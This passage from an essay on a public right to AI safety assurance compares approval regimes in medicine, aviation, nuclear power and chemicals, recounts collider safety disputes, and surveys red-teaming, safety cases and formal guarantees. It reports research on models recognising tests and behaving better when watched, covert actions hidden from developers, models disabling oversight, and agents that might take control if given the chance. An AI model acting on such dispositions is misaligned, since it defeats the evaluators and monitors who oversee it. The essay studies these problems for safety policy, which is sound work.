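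Ann, who would rather wait for a safer system, would have the best chance of winning a human rights case if she lived in Manchester, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain and a British company might be about to deploy a powerful model. She would sue the government, because the Convention does not bind the company, and she would go to the British courts before the European Court of Human Rights. She would do well to act through an association. Her case would be stronger if it concerned a particular model with a demonstrated danger, such as useful help with making a biological weapon, rather than superintelligence in general.

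Ann should also keep her claim modest, because no judgment so far entitles her to an order that the company prove its model safe before deploying it. *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva* would support a claim that Britain needs adequate rules for a dangerous activity, though ministers could choose the rules. *Tătar* would support a claim that the government must assess the danger and let the public see the studies. The government would reply that the risk is too speculative for any of these cases to apply, and today it might well win. If Ann won, she would learn what the government knew about the model, but ministers could still allow the company to deploy it.

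## Where must makers already prove safety first, and does the comparison hold?

The company that makes Ann's asthma inhaler had to prove that the drug was safe before selling it, but she could not get a British court to make an AI company do the same for its model. Governments require proof of safety before sale in only a few industries, often after people have died.

### Four industries that must ask first

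In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the flavour but not the toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Selling an untested drug was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which wrongly implied that they contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. The sedative thalidomide later damaged thousands of babies in the womb, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer had held up its sale in the United States by asking for better evidence. A law passed in response in 1962 requires companies to wait for the agency's approval and to show in controlled trials that a drug works.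 The FDA sets no maximum risk of death, because a cancer drug may be worth taking at a risk that would be unacceptable in a sleeping pill.

Aircraft manufacturers asked for regulation because crashes were frightening customers away, and Congress introduced federal certification in 1926. Today a manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration, or its counterpart abroad, that any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner has a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Regulators based this limit on past accidents. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. If a design has 100 ways to fail catastrophically, dividing that rate equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion. Nobody can measure a failure rate for software in the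 same way. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard used instead, under which developers document every stage of the software's life so that regulators can audit it.

In 1954, Congress let private companies build nuclear reactors if they first obtained a federal licence. No reactor accident had prompted this requirement, but the destruction of Hiroshima was well known. Applicants must satisfy what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant will adequately protect the public. The Commission adopted numerical goals after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. *Affirmative safety* (2024) reports that the risk of death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. For sudden deaths, the benchmark is the risk of dying in other accidents, which was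 then about one in 2,000 a year, so the limit is about one in two million a year. Designers must also show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years per reactor. If the world's roughly 440 reactors all operated at that limit, one core would be damaged about every 23 years.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, which took effect in 2007, was a response to a backlog rather than a disaster. About 100,000 chemicals were already on sale when testing rules for new ones began in 1981, and officials who wanted to restrict an old one had to investigate it themselves. They had selected only 141 for detailed study. REACH shifted this work to companies under the rule "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register its hazards with an agency in Helsinki, and from ten tonnes must also assess whether people can use it safely.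 The agency examines only a fraction of these files in depth, so for most chemicals the company judges its own evidence. Companies need permission for each use of the most dangerous chemicals.

Companies can sell most other products without first proving them safe, and they answer for any damage later. In the United States, a company can sell a new toaster without anyone's approval. If the toaster burns down a kitchen, the owner can sue and a regulator can order a recall. This works fairly well because one fire reveals the fault before most of the toasters have caused any harm.

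### What proof has cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the American drug market before and after the 1962 law. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the decade before it, and about 16 a year afterwards. He found little evidence that the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, and estimated that patients lost as much as they would have from a 5–10% tax on their prescriptions. Other researchers showed that many medicines reached British patients years before they reached Americans.

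Defenders of the law reply that the number of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s, and that it fell in Britain too. But the American fall was steeper, so regulation probably caused part of it. The defenders have better evidence for their claim that many of the older drugs were worthless. The FDA reviewed some 3,400 medicines it had allowed onto the market under the 1938 law and found that nearly a third did not work.

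Later evidence suggests that much of the harm came from slow reviews rather than from requiring proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Bernard could cite this study against an understaffed AI regulator, but the drug companies still had to prove their drugs were safe before selling them.

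The blogger who proposed a right to protection from catastrophic AI named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the regulator not to copy. American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and utilities stopped ordering them. Critics blame rules that changed while plants were being built. If they are right, the rules caused many deaths, because utilities burned coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels.

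Defenders of the regulator blame high interest rates, weak demand for electricity and badly run building sites. South Korea also licenses its reactors, and its costs fell as it kept building similar ones. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of an American reactor's containment building had more than doubled since 1976, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise. Both sides could accept that it is cheaper to settle the rules before construction starts. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours serious consideration of an approval regime for the most advanced AI, likewise recommends several preparatory steps before a government imposes one.

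### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists have twice had to consider whether their work might put the whole world at risk, which drug companies and reactor operators do not do. Before the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, Manhattan Project scientists asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread until it had killed everything on Earth. Their calculations indicated that the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They went ahead with the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

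The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that the calculated figure was slightly lower (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Kent cannot see how anyone could have calculated such a number. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

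Häggström compares the Trinity nuclear test to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The physicists' report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere ends by calling further work "highly desirable", and OpenAI wrote that "further research is needed" on whether its model could copy itself and gather resources. In both cases, he says, the people in charge went ahead without knowing it was safe. The parallel is imperfect, partly because the report he quotes is dated 1946, after the test. Kent also thinks the report rules out a runaway reaction fairly conclusively from well-established physics, whereas OpenAI had no comparable theory of what its model could do.

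The public could not demand proof of safety because it did not know about the risk. The army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that the question about the atmosphere was still not public in June 1946, when Congress passed the two main statutes that Americans use to challenge federal agencies. One of them only allows compensation after damage has occurred, and neither was written with such dangers in mind.

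### The colliders and the Moon

In 1999 newspapers reported that a new particle accelerator on Long Island, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might destroy the Earth. The scenario physicists took most seriously was that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the planet. There were good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which runs the collider, also commissioned a review that looked for evidence in space.

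Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions similar to those planned at RHIC, and it has survived. On one of the reviewers' more cautious sets of assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to make a deadly strangelet, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a chance of e⁻¹, or 37%, of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but not a risk of one in 10,000. The reviewers nevertheless said that this bound on the risk left "a comfortable margin of error", and Kent suspects that they confused ruling out near-certain disaster with ruling out a one-in-10,000 risk.

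A second group of physicists put the risk below one in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years, and added that running it for 500 million years would be safe. But that is 50 million ten-year periods, and if the risk in each were at the group's upper limit, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%.

These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. He objects that people offered the bounds as sufficient reassurance by themselves. With six billion people alive, a risk of one in 50 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and he doubts that any government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The second group's leader called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

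To find a better limit, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the yearly risk of seriously harming a small group of people below one in a million. If we should tolerate at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing five people, then to be consistent we should tolerate at most about a one-in-10¹⁵ yearly risk of killing everyone. Counting future generations lowers the limit to one in 10²². Some physicists preferred to compare the collider's risk with the risk of an asteroid causing human extinction, which is perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent replies that the owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. He admits that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but nobody had made that case for RHIC.

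The first reviewers withdrew their reassurances after Kent objected, and tightened their weakest bound on the risk to one in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. But the government had authorised the collider based partly on the first version of their review, and Kent knows of no attempt to seek permission again. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original in 2003. According to Johnson, the laboratory later upgraded the machine without a new safety assessment, whereas federal agencies often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

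In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent explains why physicists might misjudge whether an experiment is safe. They routinely ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, which is sensible when a mistake wastes a few months' work. He suggests that one group argue that the experiment is safe and another look for flaws in that argument.

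The European laboratory CERN had to defend the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva against the fear that it would make a black hole. In 1999 physicists thought gravity was too weak for any such machine to make one. New theories then suggested that the LHC might, and in 2003 a CERN group answered that the black hole would evaporate at once. Nobody had ever observed this evaporation, so *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gave a more complex argument based on cosmic rays, which have long been hitting the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars at higher energies than the LHC can reach. If such collisions were dangerous, those stars would not have survived.

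*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that CERN kept its conclusion that the collider was safe while changing its reasons. This does not show that the collider is dangerous, and CERN's last argument was its best. But four of the five reviewers belonged to CERN's own theory division, according to the title page of Ellis and colleagues' review, and the fifth had his permanent address at a research institute in Moscow. The public could read everything and dispute it, which was a great improvement on the Trinity nuclear test. Before the collider started, the German parliament also had its own research service examine the question (Lübbert 2008, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*).

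### Asking a court to stop the experiment

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes several lawsuits to stop the LHC. A Swiss court dismissed one claim because a treaty gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the collider's start, in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the judges had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. In Hawaii, two men asked for an environmental assessment because the United States had helped pay for the machine. The judge thought the dispute was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she had no jurisdiction. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the case finally failed because the plaintiffs had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and the American government did not control the collider.

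Johnson explains that judges seldom forbid conduct merely because it is risky. Normally nobody can sue a careless driver until he hits someone, though the police can stop him if he is dangerous enough. American courts have made exceptions. In the 1940s a railway in Kentucky sued a mining company whose work might bring a hillside down on the tracks. The experts were evenly divided, and the trial judge refused to intervene because a fatal landslide would need an unlikely coincidence. The appeal court reversed his decision in 1946.

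A German woman living in Zurich got the fullest answer. She feared that the Earth might have less than five years left, and wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to make the laboratory limit the collider's energy until experiments had refuted the warnings. In February 2010 the German Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to hear her complaint, but it accepted that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. If a scientific project might cause apocalyptic harm, the court said, that possibility must be practically excluded according to current science and technology. If scientists seriously discuss such a danger, or experts cannot completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions, and must hold back if it is itself taking part.

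That is the closest any of these cases comes to a right to safety assurance, but the judges limited it in two ways. Nobody can insist that the state refute every warning by experiment, because certainty is impossible at the limits of knowledge and society has to live with the remaining doubt. The person who complains must also first explain coherently how the danger would arise, which the woman could not do, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) reports that her remaining case failed in 2012, when a court in Münster found no reason to doubt CERN's own safety reports.

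### Is AI like any of these?

| | Medicine | Airliner | Reactor | Collider | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk? | Mainly the patient | Mainly passengers | Workers and neighbours | Everyone, if the fears were right | Users, and perhaps everyone |
| Do experts know how it could fail? | Often only after trials | Mostly | Mostly | In theory only | In part |
| Does it change after approval? | Hardly | Through approved modifications | Slowly | Through upgrades | Often |
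| Could anyone compensate the victims? | Usually | Usually | Up to a point | No | Not after extinction |

Nuclear reactors are a better comparison for AI than drugs or aircraft, because reactors and AI both endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Patients can refuse a drug, and passengers can take the train instead of flying. The case for requiring proof of safety is therefore stronger for AI than for medicines, where someone might reasonably say that an informed adult should be free to take the risk.

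Drug trials show that a company can sometimes prove a product safe enough without fully understanding it. If 3,000 patients take a pill and none suffers a particular reaction, we can be 95% confident that the reaction affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. An AI company could test for lesser harms in the same way, by giving a model to a few thousand customers and counting what goes wrong. But it could not use this method to show that a launch had less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody, because that would take about three million independent trials, each risking everybody's life. Aircraft engineers estimate very small risks by calculating how separate parts might fail together, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a large AI model. Physicists could argue that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions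 of years without destroying it, but we have no such natural record for superintelligence.

A drug stays the same after it passes its trials, but AI companies keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools, and Häggström notes that users go on discovering abilities for months after a release. Aviation has had trouble with much smaller changes. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a modified version of a 1960s aircraft, and its own employees did part of the checking on the regulator's behalf. New software on the plane contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. An approval regime for AI would need rules for which changes require a new approval and who is independent enough to judge them.

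Nuclear law addresses the problem of compensation but does not solve it. Since 1957, American law has capped what the industry must pay after an accident, but Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap does not limit the damage. Johnson quotes the English rule that a man who keeps something dangerous on his land does so at his own peril, and replies that a catastrophic experiment endangers everyone. This shared danger is a reason to require evidence of safety beforehand, and it applies at least as strongly to AI as to reactors.

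AI is in one respect a harder case than colliders or reactors, because it might threaten everyone, as people feared colliders would, and also save lives, as medicines do. Practically nobody would have died if physicists had waited ten years to look for new particles. So Kent's limit of one in 10¹⁵, which made some sense for a physics experiment, cannot simply be applied to AI. *Affirmative safety* suggests one in 100,000 as an example of an acceptable risk of losing control of AI. If losing control killed everyone, that risk would mean 80,000 expected deaths, more than the number implied by the collider bound that Kent found inadequate.

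### A right, or only a policy?

The four approval regimes show that an industry can survive having to prove safety first, but they do not establish that the public has a right to that proof. In Hohfeld's terms, the public has used its power to make rules. Congress could repeal the drug laws next year, and only the government can enforce their approval requirement. An American who learns that a company is selling an unapproved medicine can report it to the FDA, but she cannot sue to make the company seek approval.

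In U.S. nuclear licensing, anyone whose interests a proposed reactor may affect can request a hearing, and can challenge the evidence there if she raises a specific objection. She can still lose, and Congress, which created this right, could abolish it. But a legislature can give each person a right to have the evidence tested without giving her a veto.

The German judges went further, because they derived their standard from a constitutional right to life that an ordinary statute cannot repeal. But they stated it in an order refusing to hear a case, which has less authority than a full judgment, and the standard binds the state rather than the laboratory. Someone who complained about AI could offer the judges much more than the woman in Zurich did, including an explanation of how the harm could happen, experiments in which models disabled their oversight, and warnings from developers. The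 government would answer that respected scientists still find loss of control implausible. It would also have less power to help that person, since Germany has a vote on CERN's council but none on OpenAI's board.

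## What would count as showing that an AI is safe?

The German judges held that the state may take part in a project that might cause an apocalypse only if current science practically rules out that outcome. Physicists could cite cosmic rays as evidence of safety. AI developers have no similar evidence, so a right to have their systems shown to be safe might amount to a right to have them banned.

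In a 2023 online forum discussion, one contributor proposed that developers should have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that their models are safe. Another replied that the proposal was most naturally read as a ban on all AI development, since nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, and that people who want a ban should say so. The objector thought the requirement would make sense if engineers already knew how to build a safe model and regulators only had to make everyone build that kind. Without that knowledge, officials might instead demand a 6,000-page document that only a company with a large compliance department could produce, or proof of some narrow point, such as that a chatbot never prints a racial slur.

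The proposer denied wanting a ban. Another participant suggested asking developers for evidence of safety instead of proof, and expected them to provide it by reporting how hard they had looked for problems without finding any.

### Tests that find no danger

For most of their models, the evidence of safety that AI companies have offered is roughly that they looked hard for problems and found none. Before a release, they measure what the model can do and have people try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that red-teamers can miss a serious fault. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

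Even a perfect test supports only modest conclusions about rare failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure we can be 95% confident that

p < 3/n

This is where the figure of three million clean trials for a one-in-a-million failure rate comes from.

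Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without one, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is three failures per million miles. Even that limit assumes that driving conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around robot cars once they are used to them.

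A chatbot company can run trials much more cheaply than a carmaker can. Ten million test conversations without a failure would put the failure rate below three in ten million. If customers then held a billion conversations a day, there could still be up to 300 failures daily. The company might accept that if each failure ruined a dinner, but not if each one gave a user working instructions for a biological weapon.

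Tests can no longer rule out dangerous abilities in the strongest models. In May 2025, Anthropic conceded in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on what it found before release, that it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons, and it added stricter safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Neither company can easily keep arguing that its best models are too weak to do serious damage.

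Ordinary use also exposes faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed, during limited use by the company's own staff, in ways its earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored some of the access. It took the episode as support for deploying systems gradually and learning at each step. Gradual deployment is a sensible way to find faults that do limited damage. But the staff were already using the model when they discovered these faults, and a right to safety assurance applies to internal deployment too.

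### Models that recognise a test

Three million clean trials show very little if the model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues examined whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. That same year, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, though a model may also notice a test without mentioning it.

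Models seem to behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, working with OpenAI, trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, which hide something relevant from its users or developers. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and it behaved better when it did, so part of the improvement may have come from knowing it was being tested. By February 2026, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had decided not to give a formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. The model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without long further experiments.

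Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues turned this worry into a general argument in *Science* in 2024, about agents that can plan over long periods better than people can. Suppose a developer tests whether such an agent would take control if it had the chance. If the test offers no real chance, a capable agent may realise this and behave well, so the developer learns nothing. If the chance is real and the agent takes it, the test causes the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no test of these agents is both safe and informative, and that governments should not let anyone build them.

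Testing weaker agents offers some reassurance about stronger ones, because dangerous dispositions may show up first in agents that developers can test safely. The faults researchers have caught so far are examples. But this reassurance depends on the stronger agent resembling the weaker one, and an agent may be harmless only while it has no prospect of succeeding at causing harm.

A better reply is to look for other kinds of evidence. One participant in the 2023 forum debate pointed out that catching a deceptive model requires outwitting something that is trying to avoid detection, but training a model that never becomes deceptive may not require this. If regulators accepted only outside test results, developers would work on passing the tests and might neglect that training.

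### Limits that a regulator sets

*Affirmative safety* proposes that the regulator list the risks that matter and set a limit for each. The developer would then have to show that its AI's risks are below all of these limits, and a lack of evidence of harm would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits include a 1 in 100,000 chance of a biological weapon made with the help of AI, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. The regulator would also have to say whether each limit covers a single release or the whole industry, since small risks add up over many releases.

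*Affirmative safety* describes three kinds of technical evidence that a developer could offer. Behavioural evidence comes from what the model does. One way to gather it is an experiment called sandwiching, in which a novice trains the model on a task he doesn't fully understand, and an expert then checks whether it learned to do the task properly or only to give answers that please the novice. Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. A regulator might give the developer two models that behave identically and ask which one follows instructions only when its inputs suggest it is being watched. A harder version would use 100 models, without telling the developer how many were deceptive. Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system, and whether that method could have produced a dangerous one.

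The regulator would also look at the company, including how well it guards its models against theft and whether it could shut one down in an emergency. By contrast, the 2023 risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary and sets no limits. However, it says that where catastrophic risks are present, development should stop safely until people can manage them.

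Cognitive evidence would help most with models that can tell when they are being tested, but in 2024 it was the least developed kind of evidence. *Affirmative safety* found no result that year from research on the inside of models that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has since agreed, in November 2026, to let Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, examine its training runs.

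A numerical limit is still open to the objection that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made to estimates of extinction risk. A developer that reported a risk of 1 in 120,000 would have no past cases and no tested theory to support the figure. It could satisfy the regulator by adjusting its assumptions until the figure met the limit.

### Safety cases

Engineers on oil rigs and railways often write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular kind of deployment. It starts with one main claim, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe if the developer's own programmers use it. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough to support with a test, a measurement or theory. Critics can then challenge a particular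 step. Because a safety case covers only one kind of deployment, a case for letting the programmers use a model would not cover selling it to the public.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments a developer could use to show that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not cause a catastrophe even without them. For systems too advanced for people to judge, the developer might rely on the advice of other AI systems that it has good reason to trust. The first argument is the easiest to support but the first to fail as models improve, and Astra's hacking ability has already weakened it.

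Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows what the next stage of argument involves. According to thezvi, Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

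These claims have the merit of being specific enough to be proved wrong. They also depend on each other. If the fourth is false, the second and third are much weaker, because an undetectable attempt would look the same as no attempt.

OpenAI endorsed the method on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

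OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier AI ask developers to avoid rewarding models that cheat, to keep records that no one can alter, and to monitor training as it happens. Developers should also track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which they will stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, that each should be able to veto the run, and that training should pause automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover training but not deployment.

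OpenAI extended the idea to deployment in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The company relies on four layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. If each layer failed one time in 100, independently of the others, all four would fail together one time in 100 million. But if there were even a one-in-1,000 chance that a single weakness would defeat all four, the combined risk would be at least one in 1,000. To show that layers make a model safe, a developer therefore needs evidence that they would not all fail for the same reason, such as the model being skilled at deceiving people.

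Safety cases have failed in older industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for it, which an official inquiry found was full of errors and a missed opportunity to discover the fault. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe, and treated the work as a formality. The forum's objector feared something similar from a 6,000-page proof. The value of a safety case depends on how well its readers look for faults in it.

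### Mathematical guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, not just an argument. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect everything relevant to the specification. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in that model and issues a certificate that others can inspect. The certificate may be a proof that covers every possible input, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

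This works well for a lift. The specification might be that the doors never open between floors. The world model needs only the shaft, the car and the motor, and software can check every state the controller could reach. For a general-purpose AI, the specification might be that it never causes harm to anyone. Somebody would have to define "harm" and "cause" exactly, and the world model would have to include doctors, stock markets and armies. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that these terms are hard to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once, and a world model that errs on the side of predicting harm.

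A formal guarantee would not depend on catching the model misbehaving, so it would avoid the problem of models recognising tests. People would not have to follow the proof line by line, since a short, trustworthy program can check a very long one. But *Affirmative safety* found few formal guarantees for frontier systems in 2024, and no large general-purpose model on sale today comes with a guarantee against catastrophe. Narrower systems are more promising. An AI that only proposes molecules for chemists to examine has a limited range of outputs, so its designers might be able to prove something useful about it, and Bernard might get his medicine from such a system.

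### When the argument itself is wrong

Any argument for safety may contain a mistake, and for very small risks the chance of a mistake can matter more than the risk the argument describes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about the collider at CERN. The true risk combines two possibilities:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

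Suppose a developer argues that its system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, then the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, so the total risk is about 10,000 times what the developer claimed.

| Risk that the argument claims | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Real risk |
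|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1% | about 1 in 90 million |

Strengthening the claim from one in a billion to one in a trillion achieves almost nothing if the argument behind it could be flawed. The developer has to make a flaw less likely, and a second argument on different grounds can help. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, as in the last row. But two arguments by the same team, using the same data, are unlikely to have unrelated flaws.

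This calculation also applies to a mathematical guarantee, because even a perfect proof can rely on a world model that leaves out something important. Few people would put the chance of such an omission below one in 1,000 for a model of all human society.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is also optimistic for a new field. The reviewers of the collider on Long Island were experienced physicists with well-tested theories, and they still had to withdraw some of their reassurances. If the chance of error is a more realistic 1 in 100, then even with a superb argument, a developer's risk would be ten times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that *Affirmative safety* suggests.

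### Who sets the limit, and who checks the evidence?

Engineers can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to say how much of it other people should accept. Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% total risk of extinction, while Adrian Kent's limit for a physics experiment was about one in 10¹⁵ a year. No measurement could settle this disagreement, because it depends on what the benefits are worth and who receives them.

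At present, developers mostly choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Leading AI companies have published safety policies that aim to keep risks at "an acceptable level", in the words of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Shared standards would stop a careless company from undercutting a careful one, but the companies would still choose how much risk to impose on everybody else. *Affirmative safety* gives that choice to regulators. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide by collective deliberation, which fits better with the idea that the public has a right.

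Checking the evidence is a separate job, and it depends more on expertise and access than on a mandate from voters. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, the managers with a veto all work for the company. They know the system best, but they are also checking their own company's work. In November 2026 OpenAI therefore brought in staff from four outside organisations: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions.

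Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the access they have been given falls well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

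The criticism matters because of the calculation about flawed arguments. An inspector who sees only what the company selects will tend to share the company's blind spots, so his agreement does little to reduce the chance of a mistake. He also has a reason to soften his criticism if the company chose him and can decline to invite him back. Employees who doubt a safety case may be the best source of independent objections.

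### A strict standard or a weak one?

Defenders of the right to safety assurance seem to face a dilemma. If showing safety requires a guarantee, no developer can deploy a powerful system, and the forum's objector was right to call the demand a ban. If passing a set of tests is enough, developers can meet the demand, but the public learns little about the dangers it fears most.

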